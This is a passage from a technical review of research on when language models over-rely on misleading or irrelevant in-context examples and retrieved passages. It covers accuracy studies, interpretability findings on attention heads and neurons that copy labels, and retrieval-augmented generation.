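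This is over-trust in the strict sense, since Liu reports zero-shot accuracy of 90% to 100% for several of these models. Liu attributes it to the models treating the labels in the prompt as a complete list of permitted answers. When the labels were assorted nonsense words, the models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2% and put much of the rest on the nonsense words. Instruction-tuned models made the same error with plain prompts. In Llama 3.2 3B, the normal chat format reduced the accuracy gap to 18 points, but its effect varied between model families.

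### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Correctly labelled examples can also mislead a model. In a sentiment test on SST-2, Qiu and colleagues replaced 25% to 100% of the 32 examples with edited versions. For instance, they changed a sentence saying that the writer can call a film wonderful to say that the writer *can't*, and changed its label from "positive" to "negative". They repeated each condition with 100 random seeds. Every example and the query came with an instruction identifying the task as sentiment analysis, so confusion about the task is unlikely.

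The control prompts kept the same format and possible answers but replaced the example sentences with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east."

| Accuracy on SST-2 | Zero-shot | 32 original examples | 75% edited | 100% edited | 100% neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 80.3% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.2% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 97.3% | 95.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
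| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 90.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 95.9% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 94.6% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 99.1% | 100.0% | 97.7% | 92.1% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
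| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

Seven of the models in the table scored more than five points lower than they did zero-shot when all the examples were edited. Qiu and colleagues also tested four Qwen2.5 models, which either lost less than a point or improved.

In most of the models, the neutral facts, which are more obviously irrelevant, did much less harm than the edited reviews. When a model can already do a task, an example that looks like the query but calls for different handling seems more dangerous than an unrelated one. Min and colleagues got a different result with unrelated inputs, perhaps because their older models needed the examples to show what kind of text to expect, and these models didn't.

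Qiu and colleagues also tested the same prompts on edited sentences, and 11 of the 15 models did worse with the original examples than with none. Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 93.6% without examples to 48.0% with 32 ordinary, correct ones, and Qwen3.5 9B's fell from 84.5% to 46.1%. This is probably because a negated sentence looks much like a positive example, so the model gives it the same label. The two largest recent models improved with the examples, Gemma 4 31B from 97.3% to 99.9% and Qwen3.5 27B from 91.8% to 96.7%.

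The researchers attribute this to a shift in the evidence the prompt supplies. Suppose the model gives each example a weight, and the weights add up to one. The total weight on edited examples, m, then determines which kind of sentence the model is prepared for. If 24 of 32 examples are edited and all count equally, m is 0.75. If each edited example counts twice as much as an original example, m rises to 0.86, and if it counts half as much, m falls to 0.60. The same prompt can therefore affect two models differently if they weight the examples differently.

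Under this explanation, even a correctly labeled example can have negative utility. Removing one edited example of weight w lowers m to (m − w)/(1 − w), as long as some original examples remain. If a larger m raises the error on ordinary queries, removing the example reduces that error.

If this account is right, edited examples should help with edited queries. They usually did. Llama 2 7B recovered from 48.0% to 88.7% when all its examples were edited, and Qwen3.5 9B from 46.1% to 93.9%. But Gemma 4 2B fell from 46.1% to 28.8% and Qwen3.5 2B from 39.2% to 15.8%, so something else must go wrong in the smallest models. Qiu and colleagues don't measure the weights directly, and they call their account an abstraction rather than a complete mechanism.

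### Worked examples for reasoning models

A model that reasons step by step can copy more than a label from an example. *From Harm to Help* tested five such models, versions of Qwen3 and of DeepSeek-R1 with up to 32 billion parameters. For each question, the prompt included full solutions, written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, to the most similar problems found in a collection of 114,000.

Accuracy fell in every model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one worked example lowered accuracy by about 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one example lowered it by 1 to 5 points, and three lowered it by 4 to 8.

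In one of the paper's cases, the worked example and the question both use the digits 1 to 8. The example is about forming two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference, and its solution splits the digits into two groups that each sum to about 18. The question is about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model applied the same split to the question and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each sum to 18.

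The model correctly concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions have equal sums, though *From Harm to Help* presents this as a misapplied shortcut. The eight digits sum to 36. Divisibility by 11 requires the difference between the two position sums to be a multiple of 11, and the difference must be even because the sums add up to 36, so it can only be 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would make one sum 7, which is impossible because four different digits sum to at least 10, so both sums are 18. The model missed that a number divisible by 22 must also end in an even digit. Exactly half of the 4,608 arrangements with equal sums do, so ignoring this condition doubles the count. The model seems to have copied a correct step instead of completing the analysis.

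A chemistry problem shows a false step more clearly. The worked example and the question both asked for a ranking of compounds. The example used a simple ranking rule, and the model then sorted groups attached to a benzene ring by an equally simple rule, which is wrong for halogens. Other failures did not involve copying. In a seating problem, the example showed how to list forbidden pairs, but the model didn't adapt the method to forbidden triples.

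The accuracy figures don't show how much of the loss comes from copying. The example solutions for AIME averaged about 6,100 tokens, so three of them added more than 18,000 tokens to the prompt. A comparison with unrelated solutions of the same length would have separated the effect of resemblance from the effect of length. The researchers also tried removing the worked example after the model had written its reasoning but before it gave its final answer. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the example also interferes at the last step, although removing it shortens the prompt too.

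### Wrong answers in text generation

The early finding that wrong labels do little harm came from tasks with a fixed set of answers. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, tested Llama 2 7B on question answering, reading comprehension and code generation, and found that wrong outputs in the prompt's examples clearly reduced accuracy.

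Gao and colleagues compared two kinds of wrong answer in the prompt's examples. In one case, the query asks for the smallest structural units of living things, and the example asks for the smallest unit of an organ. The correct answer to both is "cells". When the example's answer was "tissues", which is wrong but on topic, the model answered "tissues". When it was "Earth", the model answered "Earth". Across the tasks, unrelated answers did more harm than plausible wrong ones. Gao and colleagues call the unrelated answers irrelevant noise, but both kinds are false labels in the sense used here, because the example's question was relevant to the query.

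With a fixed proportion of wrong answers in the pool, prompts with eight examples generally did worse than prompts with two. Choosing the examples most similar to the query also lost its usual advantage. A false label in classification still shows the model one of the possible answers, but a wrong answer in text generation, such as "Earth", gives it almost no useful information, and the model is more likely to copy that answer when the example's question resembles the query.

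### Frontier models in 2026

Newer and more capable models still follow misleading examples in some tests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, wrote 3,500 prompts in which worked examples illustrate a false rule in a subject such as physics or history. In one, a user proposes that the force on an object is its mass times its *final* velocity, divided by the time taken. Three sample calculations apply this rule. The final question is what average force actually acts on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The false rule gives 24 newtons, but the correct answer is 8, because the force depends on the change in velocity.

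GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true answer to 49.6% of the queries and the false rule's answer to 40.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the true answer to 12.9% and the false rule's answer to 81.9%. Four other models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, were in between, and all four gave the false rule's answer more often than the true one.

The user in the prompt also says that the rule is true, so these figures don't measure the effect of the examples alone. A model that answers 24 may be deferring to the user, or may take the question to be about the user's own definition of force. Li and colleagues separated the two influences only in Qwen3 base models. Among answers that matched either rule, the share that were true rose by 29.8 points on average when they removed the examples and by 7.5 points when they removed the user's statement. The examples had more influence in those models, but this may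 not hold for GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini.

In other recent studies, examples helped or made little difference. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could work out positions in a network described only in the prompt. GPT-6.1-Terra answered more than 80% correctly with 32 examples, and the stronger models benefited substantially from them. The models could not get the answers from their weights, so relying on the prompt was the right strategy. *FewMMBench* (2026) tested prompts that combine text with images. When instruction-tuned models already did well without examples, adding either random or retrieved ones slightly improved or worsened their results.

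### Which conditions make harm more likely?

The **share of unhelpful examples** is the best-supported factor, because Qiu and colleagues varied it while keeping the models, queries and number of examples the same. Editing half the examples lowered Llama 2 7B's score by 5 points, and editing the other half lowered it by a further 38, so the harm was not proportional. By contrast, when a model averages labels, the first few irrelevant examples cause most of the harm. A few suitable examples seem to be enough to guide the model, much as one "dog" label among eight kept Qwen3-8B from always answering "cat".

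The position of the unhelpful examples can matter as much as their share. Kossen and colleagues showed models equal numbers of ordinary and flipped labels, changed only the order, and found that predictions leaned towards whichever kind came last. Qiu and colleagues found the same tendency in Llama 2 7B, which scored 58.1% with 28 edited examples closest to the query and 70.1% with them first. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with the edited examples first, so no position is safe for every model.

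**Surface overlap** also has some support from a controlled comparison. When Qiu and colleagues made the edited sentences look less like the originals, accuracy fell less at low replacement rates. However, that experiment varied how closely the examples resembled each other, not how closely they resembled the query. The evidence from reasoning models comes from selected cases, because those tests used only examples found by searching for similar problems.

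**Task difficulty** seems to matter, but the evidence is less consistent. Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to eight worked logic problems, kept the answers correct, and tested the models at three levels of difficulty. Qwen2.5 14B gained 1.1 points on easy problems but lost 2.8 on medium ones and 6.9 on hard ones. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern and ended slightly below its zero-shot score on the hard problems. But Gemma 4 4B lost 4.3 points on medium problems and almost nothing on hard ones. The levels also contain different problems, which may differ in more than difficulty.

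**Model size** helps against only some misleading examples. In the sentiment and logic tests, larger models were usually steadier, and Qwen3.5 27B lost only half a point on the hard logic problems. But Llama 2 13B was less affected by edited reviews than the 70B version. Larger models also did slightly worse with the false rules of Li and colleagues. From the 0.6B to the 14B version of Qwen3, the score on a general test of in-context learning rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, while the share of true answers among those matching either rule fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. Larger models are better at finding the rule behind a set of examples, which can hurt when the rule is false.

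**Weak prior knowledge** plausibly makes a model easier to mislead, but the evidence is mostly indirect. When Kossen and colleagues changed only the label names, models learned arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" faster than flipped ones, which shows that existing associations make it harder to learn from examples that contradict them. Yet knowing the answer doesn't always protect a model. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured how often models solved spatial puzzles with and without two wrong answers earlier in the conversation (these were conversation turns, not labelled examples). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two success rates had a correlation of 0.73, so the puzzles it still solved were mostly those it solved reliably without the wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, the correlation was only 0.13, and the wrong answers could steer it away from answers it had been giving consistently. The direct test is to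 teach a model more about a task and then show it the same misleading examples. Chan and colleagues did this with Gemini Nano, but on only eight questions.

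## What happens inside a model when it copies an example's label?

Prompts with flipped labels show whether a model follows its examples, but not how a label gets from an example to the answer. To find out, researchers look for parts of the network that are active when the model copies a label, then remove or replace them. A part's activity is only correlated with copying, but if removing the part changes the answers, that is causal evidence that it contributes.

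### How a head finds a match and copies what followed

Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads. A head gives every earlier position a match score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and brings a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current one. The information it matches against is called the key, and the information it brings over is called the value.

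An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier and "Harry" appears again, the head attends to "Potter" and makes it more likely to come next. It can locate "Potter" because another head, in an earlier layer, marks each word with the word before it, and the induction head attends to the position marked "Harry". The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) credits the discovery to Olsson and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that induction heads emerge in training just as in-context learning sharply improves. This correlation is one of their six lines of evidence.

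In a prompt with labelled examples, an attention head can match the query to an example with a similar meaning. For instance, a prompt might list "tomato: vegetable", "hockey: sport" and "horse: animal" before the query "garlic". If a head gives the label after "tomato" a score of 4 and the other two labels a score of 0, softmax turns these scores into weights of 96%, 2% and 2%, and the head correctly copies "vegetable". If the labels are then rotated so that "tomato" is labelled "sport", the scores and weights stay the same, and the head copies "sport". The circuit is still working normally, because it matches inputs and cannot check labels.

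If the query is "Paris", no example matches, so all three labels score 0 and the head averages them. Real heads can avoid this by putting their attention on the first position in the prompt, which carries little information. If that position has a fixed score of 2, it gets 71% of the weight when nothing matches and only 12% when the tomato example matches.

*Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) points out that a circuit that only repeats labels from the prompt must fail when the right label isn't among them.

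*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) provides the best evidence that language models match examples by meaning. Gao and Gao gave three models with three to four billion parameters short sentences labelled with invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. When they replaced one example's sentence with one of the opposite kind but kept its label, the odds of the right answer fell by a factor of about 18, or 2.87 on the paper's logarithmic scale. They then ran the original prompt with the keys at the label positions in nine upper layers taken from the altered prompt, which reproduced 2.35 of this drop. Replacing the sentence with a different one of the *same* kind changed the result by only 0.08, so the effect depended on the kind of event rather than the wording.

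### Heads that copy false labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave the first detailed account of how false labels take effect inside a language model. They tested 11 models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, on 14 classification datasets. They rotated the labels in the false prompts, as in the tomato example, so all inputs of a given class had the same wrong label. Each prompt contained 0 to 40 examples, or up to 20 for GPT2-XL, which can read less text at once.

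The accuracy gap between correct and false prompts starts at zero because, with no examples, there are no labels to falsify. On most datasets, the gap grew as Halawi and colleagues added examples, and for GPT-J it averaged 28 points at 40 examples. The gap was 15 points when the labels were random and 12 when half of them were correct. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the rotated label about twice as often after 40 false examples as it had at the start, so it was following the false pattern rather than just guessing.

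Halawi and colleagues then read predictions from the middle of the network using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's state, skipping the layers between. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the prompt's examples had correct or false labels. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct labels and fell with false ones, so stopping at layer 16 gave better answers to prompts with false labels than running the whole model. They call this overthinking.

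Removing only the attention heads or only the feed-forward layers from the later part of the network shows which of them does the damage.

| Average accuracy on 14 datasets | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, full model | 42.0% | 37.4% | 45.2% |
| False labels, late attention heads removed | 46.1% | 47.6% | 44.4% |
| False labels, late feed-forward layers removed | 42.9% | 38.0% | 44.8% |
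| Correct labels, full model | 54.2% | 65.5% | 61.7% |
| Correct labels, late attention heads removed | 54.1% | 64.5% | 60.9% |

In GPT-J, the late heads account for nearly all of the effect. In GPT-NeoX, removing them did not help, so this explanation depends more on GPT-J than one might expect from the number of models studied.

To find the responsible heads, Halawi and colleagues scored each one on a toy task with three labels (vegetable, sport and animal). With L possible labels, a head's score is

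(attention to labels that follow inputs of the query's class) − (attention to all other labels) / (L − 1)

If the classes are equally common, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the labels scores zero. High scores began to appear around the layers where the accuracy gap opened. This is only a correlation, so a further experiment tested causation by switching off the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. The accuracy gap shrank by an average of 38.9% on the 14 datasets, none of which had been used to choose the heads, while accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points. Switching off five random heads barely reduced the gap.

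These "false induction heads" also directly raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04.

The result was less consistent when only half the labels were false. The gap shrank by 15% on average but grew on several datasets. Much of the gap remained in every condition. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they missed some components, or that setting a head's output to zero disturbs the network in other ways.

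The idea that the model has the right answer and then discards it fits sentiment labels such as "positive", whose meaning the model learned in training. But when Halawi and colleagues renamed the labels "A" and "B", the middle layers did no better than chance under false examples. The correct answer in the middle layers therefore seems to depend on knowledge stored in the weights, which the late heads then override with labels from the context.

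### What later studies confirm and revise

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, found a similar pattern in newer models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. In one of their tasks, the model must infer a hidden arithmetic operation from solved examples, one of which uses a different operation. A single false example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average across their tests and by up to 58, and it lowered accuracy even alongside seven correct examples. When the false example changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the new answer followed the false operation 81% of the time.

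As in the earlier work, heads in late layers supported the wrong rule. But Jiao and colleagues also found heads in early and middle layers that attend heavily to certain positions in the prompt, whatever the example there contains. Masking a few heads of either type improved performance by over 10%. The harm can therefore begin before the late layers, when heads attend too much to an example because of its position rather than its meaning. The models could not do these tasks without examples, so the errors are failures to weigh conflicting examples, not over-trust in the strict sense.

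Attention heads can pass on an operation as well as a label. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied examples in which every sum was one too high, and found heads that carried the operation "add one" to the query. A model can therefore follow false examples and give an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt.

Liu, whose models answered "cat" for a dog after eight "cat" labels, found attention heads that were sufficient to promote the labels in the prompt. These heads were not necessary, so other parts of the network must be able to do the same.

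### Neurons that favour copying

Ali and colleagues looked for the source of copying in individual neurons, the units of a model's feed-forward layers, rather than in attention heads. They wrote 400 prompts to provoke copying errors, which are wrong answers that match a label in the prompt. Each prompt contained two example words labelled with their number of vowels. The two labels always differed, and neither matched the correct answer to the prompt, so copying either one always produced an error.

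The researchers used 300 of the prompts to measure each neuron's influence with a method called integrated gradients. This method raises a neuron's weights from zero to their normal values in 20 steps and adds up the effect on the gap between the probabilities of the copied label and the right answer. They then pruned the highest-scoring neurons by setting their weights to zero. They used the other 100 prompts to choose which block of the network to prune and how much of it, from 1% to 10%.

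Neurons chosen on vowel counting turned out to matter on other tasks. The table shows accuracy with one example in the prompt.

| Model and task | Unchanged | Copying neurons pruned | Random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, upper case | 24% | 51% | 23% |
| OPT-350M, antonyms | 20% | 29% | 20% |
| GPT2-Small, upper case | 24% | 53% | 34% |
| GPT2-Small, antonyms | 6% | 19% | 8% |

The random control shows that the choice of neurons matters, although in GPT2-Small about a third of the improvement on the upper-case task came from pruning itself, whichever neurons were removed. Ordinary fine-tuning on the vowel task did not improve performance on a set of word-form tasks, so practice at counting vowels can't explain the gains.

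Across 18 short tasks, pruning usually helped and rarely did much harm. The gains were largest in small models given few examples. Llama 3 8B, the largest model tested, improved from 68% to 73% on the word-form tasks with one example, and from 89% to 90% with four. Pruning also helped two Mamba models, which have no attention heads, so attention can't be the only way models copy answers.

The size of the problem is harder to judge, because a wrong answer can also match a label by chance. Suppose a model can't count vowels and picks evenly among the seven wrong numbers from 1 to 8. With two labels in the prompt, 29% of its errors would count as copies. The observed share with two examples ranged from 38% to 78%, so some models were not far above that level. On a harder object-counting task, copies made up only 10% to 24% of Llama 3 8B's errors before pruning and 4% to 15% after it.

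The pruned neurons do not seem to be part of the induction circuit. After pruning, Llama 3 8B's strongest induction heads contributed slightly more to its answers (0.171 against 0.162 on the attribution scale), and a Llama 3.1 model scored almost the same as before on tests of finding information in long texts. Ali and colleagues suggest that the neurons provide a shortcut the model uses when it is uncertain. The increase in the heads' contribution only weakly supports that idea, because it is small and reported without a margin of error. Pruning also raised Llama 3 8B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 12%, though the rise was less than 2% in most of the other models.

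These errors resemble the copied lactose sentence more than rotated labels do, because every label in the vowel prompts is correct for its own word and wrong only for the query.

### How examples add up to a summary of the task

Copying a label is useless in many tasks. If the prompt pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, neither label answers a question about Kenya, so the model needs the rule that connects each country to its capital. To study how models represent such rules, researchers use function vectors, each of which is the combined output of certain attention heads at the end of the prompt. When they add this vector to the model's internal state on a prompt without examples, the model often still performs the task, so the vector has a causal effect.

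Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied how each example contributes to this vector, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They blocked attention so that the end of the prompt could draw on only one example at a time, which gave one vector per example. A weighted sum of these vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the full prompt's vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction). Adding this sum to prompts without examples had most of the effect of adding the full prompt's vector.

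The weights in the sum depend partly on position, with later examples usually counting for more. They also depend on how clearly an example reveals the task. In a past-tense task, "go → went" is clearer than "cut → cut", which could also mean "repeat the word". Wang and colleagues built prompts of ten examples in which only three were unambiguous. Those three received 61% of the heads' attention to examples in the normal model, but only 32%, hardly more than an equal share, when the examples could not exchange information.

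To test the cause, Wang and colleagues replaced the keys of ambiguous examples with those of unambiguous ones, and the preference disappeared. They also replaced either the query or the examples with unrelated material. On most of the ambiguous tasks, though not those about capital letters, changing the query mainly affected the total attention the examples received, while changing the examples affected how that attention was divided among them.

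So these heads weight examples mostly by how much they reveal about the task, not by how closely they resemble the query. The heads that Gao and Gao studied, however, match examples to the query. The tasks probably explain the difference, since a model has to look up invented labels in the examples but doesn't have to look up a rule such as country to capital.

This sum resembles label averaging, but the network adds up task descriptions instead of answers. In Qiu and colleagues' account, correct examples do harm by shifting the total weight towards the wrong kind of input, and the sum makes that account more concrete. If the sum also holds for unrelated examples, each one would pull the summary towards its own task, whatever the query. Wang and colleagues did not test this, because every example in their prompts was compatible with the task.

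### Irrelevant text can do harm without being copied

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied truly irrelevant context, though without labels. In their running example, the model completes "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowers the score of "Berlin" by 1.1. If another word's score stayed the same, this would cut the odds of "Berlin" against that word by about two-thirds. A longer sentence about computers lowers the score by 2.3, while "The capital of France is Paris", a relevant example with a different label, raises it by 1.8.

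Copying explains very little of the loss caused by irrelevant text. The models do contain heads that repeat words from the prompt without a matching cue, which Kukreja and colleagues call parroting. When they removed the cue that an induction head needs, the copying heads kept 7% to 26% of their direct support for the copied word. But blocking those heads from attending to the irrelevant text changed the score of the right answer by between −0.01 and +0.11 in the five models tested.

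Heads whose attention moves from the query to the irrelevant text explain the loss better. These "intrusion heads" add some support for words related to that text, but they hurt the right answer mainly by contributing less from the query. This part of the evidence is correlational, since Kukreja and colleagues selected heads that both attended to the irrelevant text and gave the answer less support.

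A causal test stopped about ten such heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the context. Across four tasks in arithmetic and question answering, this recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. On maths problems, for example, Mistral 7B scored 66% without a distractor, 38% with one irrelevant sentence added, and 51% with the sentence added and the heads masked. Masking 20 heads, including some that also retrieve useful information, recovered only about 30% of the lost accuracy. Replacing the network's state at the end of the prompt with its state from a run without the distractor recovered 97.6%, but that requires knowing in advance which text to leave out.

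The effect was less consistent on the simple factual prompts that Kukreja and colleagues used to identify the heads. On those prompts, masking a set of 20 heads slightly reduced the probability of the right answer for Llama 3.1 8B when the irrelevant text was long, and had no clear effect on Qwen2.5 7B. Masking can also block useful context. When a prompt contained both useful and useless context, blocking these heads from all of it made the right answer less likely in three of the five models.

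### A switch that responds to repetition

None of these interventions explains why a model would copy from an example that matches nothing. False induction heads copy only when there is a match, and sentences about computers do harm mostly by reducing support for the answer. The most direct clue is a gate that Gao and Gao found in their label-copying circuit.

Early in the network, some heads detect whether any label has appeared more than once. If one has, a signal at the end of the prompt shifts the copying heads' attention from the first position to the labels. If no label repeats, their attention stays on the first position and they favour no label. To test whether the signal causes this shift, Gao and Gao added it at its natural strength and compared the result with the effect of a random signal of the same size.

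Because this gate responds to repetition rather than relevance, five unrelated examples that share two labels would presumably open it as readily as five useful ones. Repetition probably doesn't explain how the model copied a whole sentence from the Lithuanian prompt, since the translations there never repeat. Gao and Gao also tested only short labels, so their findings may not apply to long outputs.

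Gao and Gao also trained a small transformer from scratch on the same kind of task. It developed the matching and copying parts of the circuit whether or not training penalised copying, but it developed the gate only when training did. This fits the explanation that models over-trust examples because the examples in their training always help, so nothing teaches them when to disregard one. Running the same experiment on a model fine-tuned with similar examples, such as the one that copied the lactose sentence, would show whether its gate is missing or stays open.

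## When do models rely on irrelevant retrieved passages?

In everyday use, irrelevant text usually gets into a prompt through a search system. Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents for each question and puts the best matches in the prompt so the model can answer from them.

Many of these systems search by embedding, which means turning a text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, built a small system of this kind. It turns the question q and every passage d into 384 numbers, scales each list to length one, and scores each passage by its cosine similarity to the question:

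sim(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + q₃₈₄d₃₈₄

The three passages with the highest scores go into the prompt, but the formula doesn't check whether they contain the answer. For the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu et al., 2025) gives the example of a sentence about Lincoln's eldest son, Robert, who was born on August 1, 1843. The sentence shares the question's subject and most of its vocabulary, and it contains a date of birth, but the date is Robert's rather than Abraham's.

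The system also returns three passages no matter how poorly they match. A best match with a similarity of 0.3 enters the prompt just as one with 0.9 would. The similarity weights in Chan and colleagues' model have the same weakness.

*Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) measured how much retrieval changes individual answers. Falcon3 10B, an open model, answered 3,600 questions from each of three datasets, with and without Wikipedia passages that BM25 retrieved. The gain for each question is the natural logarithm of the ratio of answer quality with the passages to answer quality without them, so doubling the quality gives 0.69 and halving it gives −0.69. The average gain was positive on all three datasets, but most gains were near zero, and on HotpotQA more than 30% of questions had a negative gain. Some of those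 losses may be trivial, because the quality scores compare meanings and can shift with the wording.

Dado and colleagues also tried to predict the gain before the model answered. Statistics about the question alone, such as how rare its words are, did not predict the gain at all. Predictors based on the search system's scores did so only weakly, so a high similarity score is a poor sign that a passage will help.

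### What carries over from labelled examples

Names, dates and figures from an irrelevant passage can end up in the model's answer. Irrelevant passages can also draw attention away from a useful one, as irrelevant examples do. The error formulas for label averaging don't apply here, because passages have no labels to average. But the test for over-trust is still to compare the model's answers with and without the passage.

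Kukreja and colleagues compared how different kinds of context changed the score of "Berlin" on one illustrative question. A sentence stating that Berlin is Germany's capital raised the score by 4.8. A sentence naming Munich as the capital lowered it by 2.6. The longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, almost as much, even though it doesn't supply a rival answer. The single word "Calculator" lowered it by only 0.2.

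In that scheme, "related" context means a helpful example such as "The capital of France is Paris". In retrieval research, "related" usually describes a passage that shares the question's topic but lacks its answer, and such passages often do harm.

### Answers built from the question and the context

The simplest error is copying a word from the context, but models also produce wrong answers that appear nowhere in the prompt. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied these errors using 27,600 factual prompts covering 39 kinds of relation, such as the language of a film or the continent of an island. They placed a single statement about a different relation before each prompt, using up to 3,900 different statements per prompt, which gave 106 million combinations. They compared the model's most likely next word with and without the statement.

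| | Accuracy without the statement | Accuracy with it | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 47.2% | 43.1% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 35.3% | 48.0% |

Accuracy hardly changed because many answers went from one wrong word to another, and some went from wrong to right. When asked for the original language of the film *A Hunting Accident*, a model answered "English". It answered "Japanese" after a statement that Toyota makes the Toyota Alphard, and "Italian" after one about the opera composer Amilcare Ponchielli. The film is in Russian, so all three answers are wrong.

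For Llama-3, the totals also imply that right answers that became wrong exceed wrong answers that became right by 4.1 points, and that the two together make up at most 38.3 points. The irrelevant statement therefore turned a correct answer into a wrong one in about 4% to 21% of prompts. Only those cases are over-trust in the strict sense, and the published averages don't allow a narrower range.

The word "Japanese" does not appear in the statement about Toyota. Cheng and colleagues propose that the model combines the type of answer the question asks for (a language) with a feature from the context (Toyota is a Japanese company). The same context can therefore produce different errors. A statement about a Honda car leads to "Japanese" when the question asks for a language and to "Japan" when it asks for a place.

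To test this, the researchers looked at answers that ranked in the model's top three with the statement but outside its top ten without it. Such an answer ranked first in about 25% of Llama-3's prompts and 27% of Mistral's. They read 500 of these answers and found that 84.4% were of the type the question asked for, 81.6% used an identifiable feature of the context, and 71.0% met both conditions, which leaves 29% that need some other explanation.

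Evidence from inside Llama-3 supports the two-step account. When the researchers read off predictions layer by layer for one prompt, "languages" appeared first, in the middle layers, followed by "English", and "Japanese" appeared only at the end. For 1,000 prompts where the context had supplied the answer, they also blocked the final position from attending to the context in the 17th and 24th layers. The answer switched to one based on the question in 465 cases. The intervention lowered the average probability of the context-based answer by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 when it targeted two random layers.

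A larger model did not help much. In Llama-3 70B, an intruding answer still came first in about 24% of prompts. But all the models were base models without instruction tuning, and many of their unaided responses did not answer the question. Asked to name the continent of Alpha Island, one model continued with "Alpha". An irrelevant statement about Buddhism in the Indo-Greek Kingdom changed this to the name of a continent, "Asia".

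This makes copying harder to detect. The statement about Toyota pairs an input with its output, much like a labelled example from the wrong task. A model that copied blindly would answer "Toyota". A measure based on whether the context's words appear in the answer, such as the copy score of Malu and colleagues, would miss "Japanese".

### Does weak knowledge raise reliance?

A model that answers a question consistently without a passage should be less influenced by one. *When to Trust Context* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by first asking a model each question 32 times without a passage. The researchers sorted the questions by how often the answer was right: highly known (at least 85%), maybe known (30% to 85%), weakly known (above zero but below 30%) and unknown (never). They then supplied a passage with an altered answer. For example, the passage might date an Iranian village's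 2006 census to 1966 or to the impossible 2106.

The model quickly stopped following the passage on highly known questions as the altered figure moved further from the truth, but it followed the passage more than 70% of the time on weakly known and unknown questions, even for the most extreme alterations.

These passages are false rather than irrelevant, so they correspond to false labels. Much of the 70% is also not over-trust as defined here, because following a wrong passage can't lower a model's accuracy on a question it never answers correctly unaided. Accepting a date such as 2106 is the clearer fault, since a model can reject that date without knowing when the census took place.

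The accuracy figures measure over-trust better because Zhou and colleagues also calculated what each model would score on the altered questions if it relied only on its own knowledge.

| | Correct passage | Altered passage | Own knowledge, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.3% | 9.0% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 99.7% | 16.3% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98.7% | 43.0% | 47.7% |

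Haiku and Sonnet knew about the same number of answers, but altered passages lowered Haiku's score by 32 points and Sonnet's by fewer than 5. Knowledge affects which questions a model gets wrong, but it can't explain the difference between these two models. All four are old by now, and the newest dates from early 2025.

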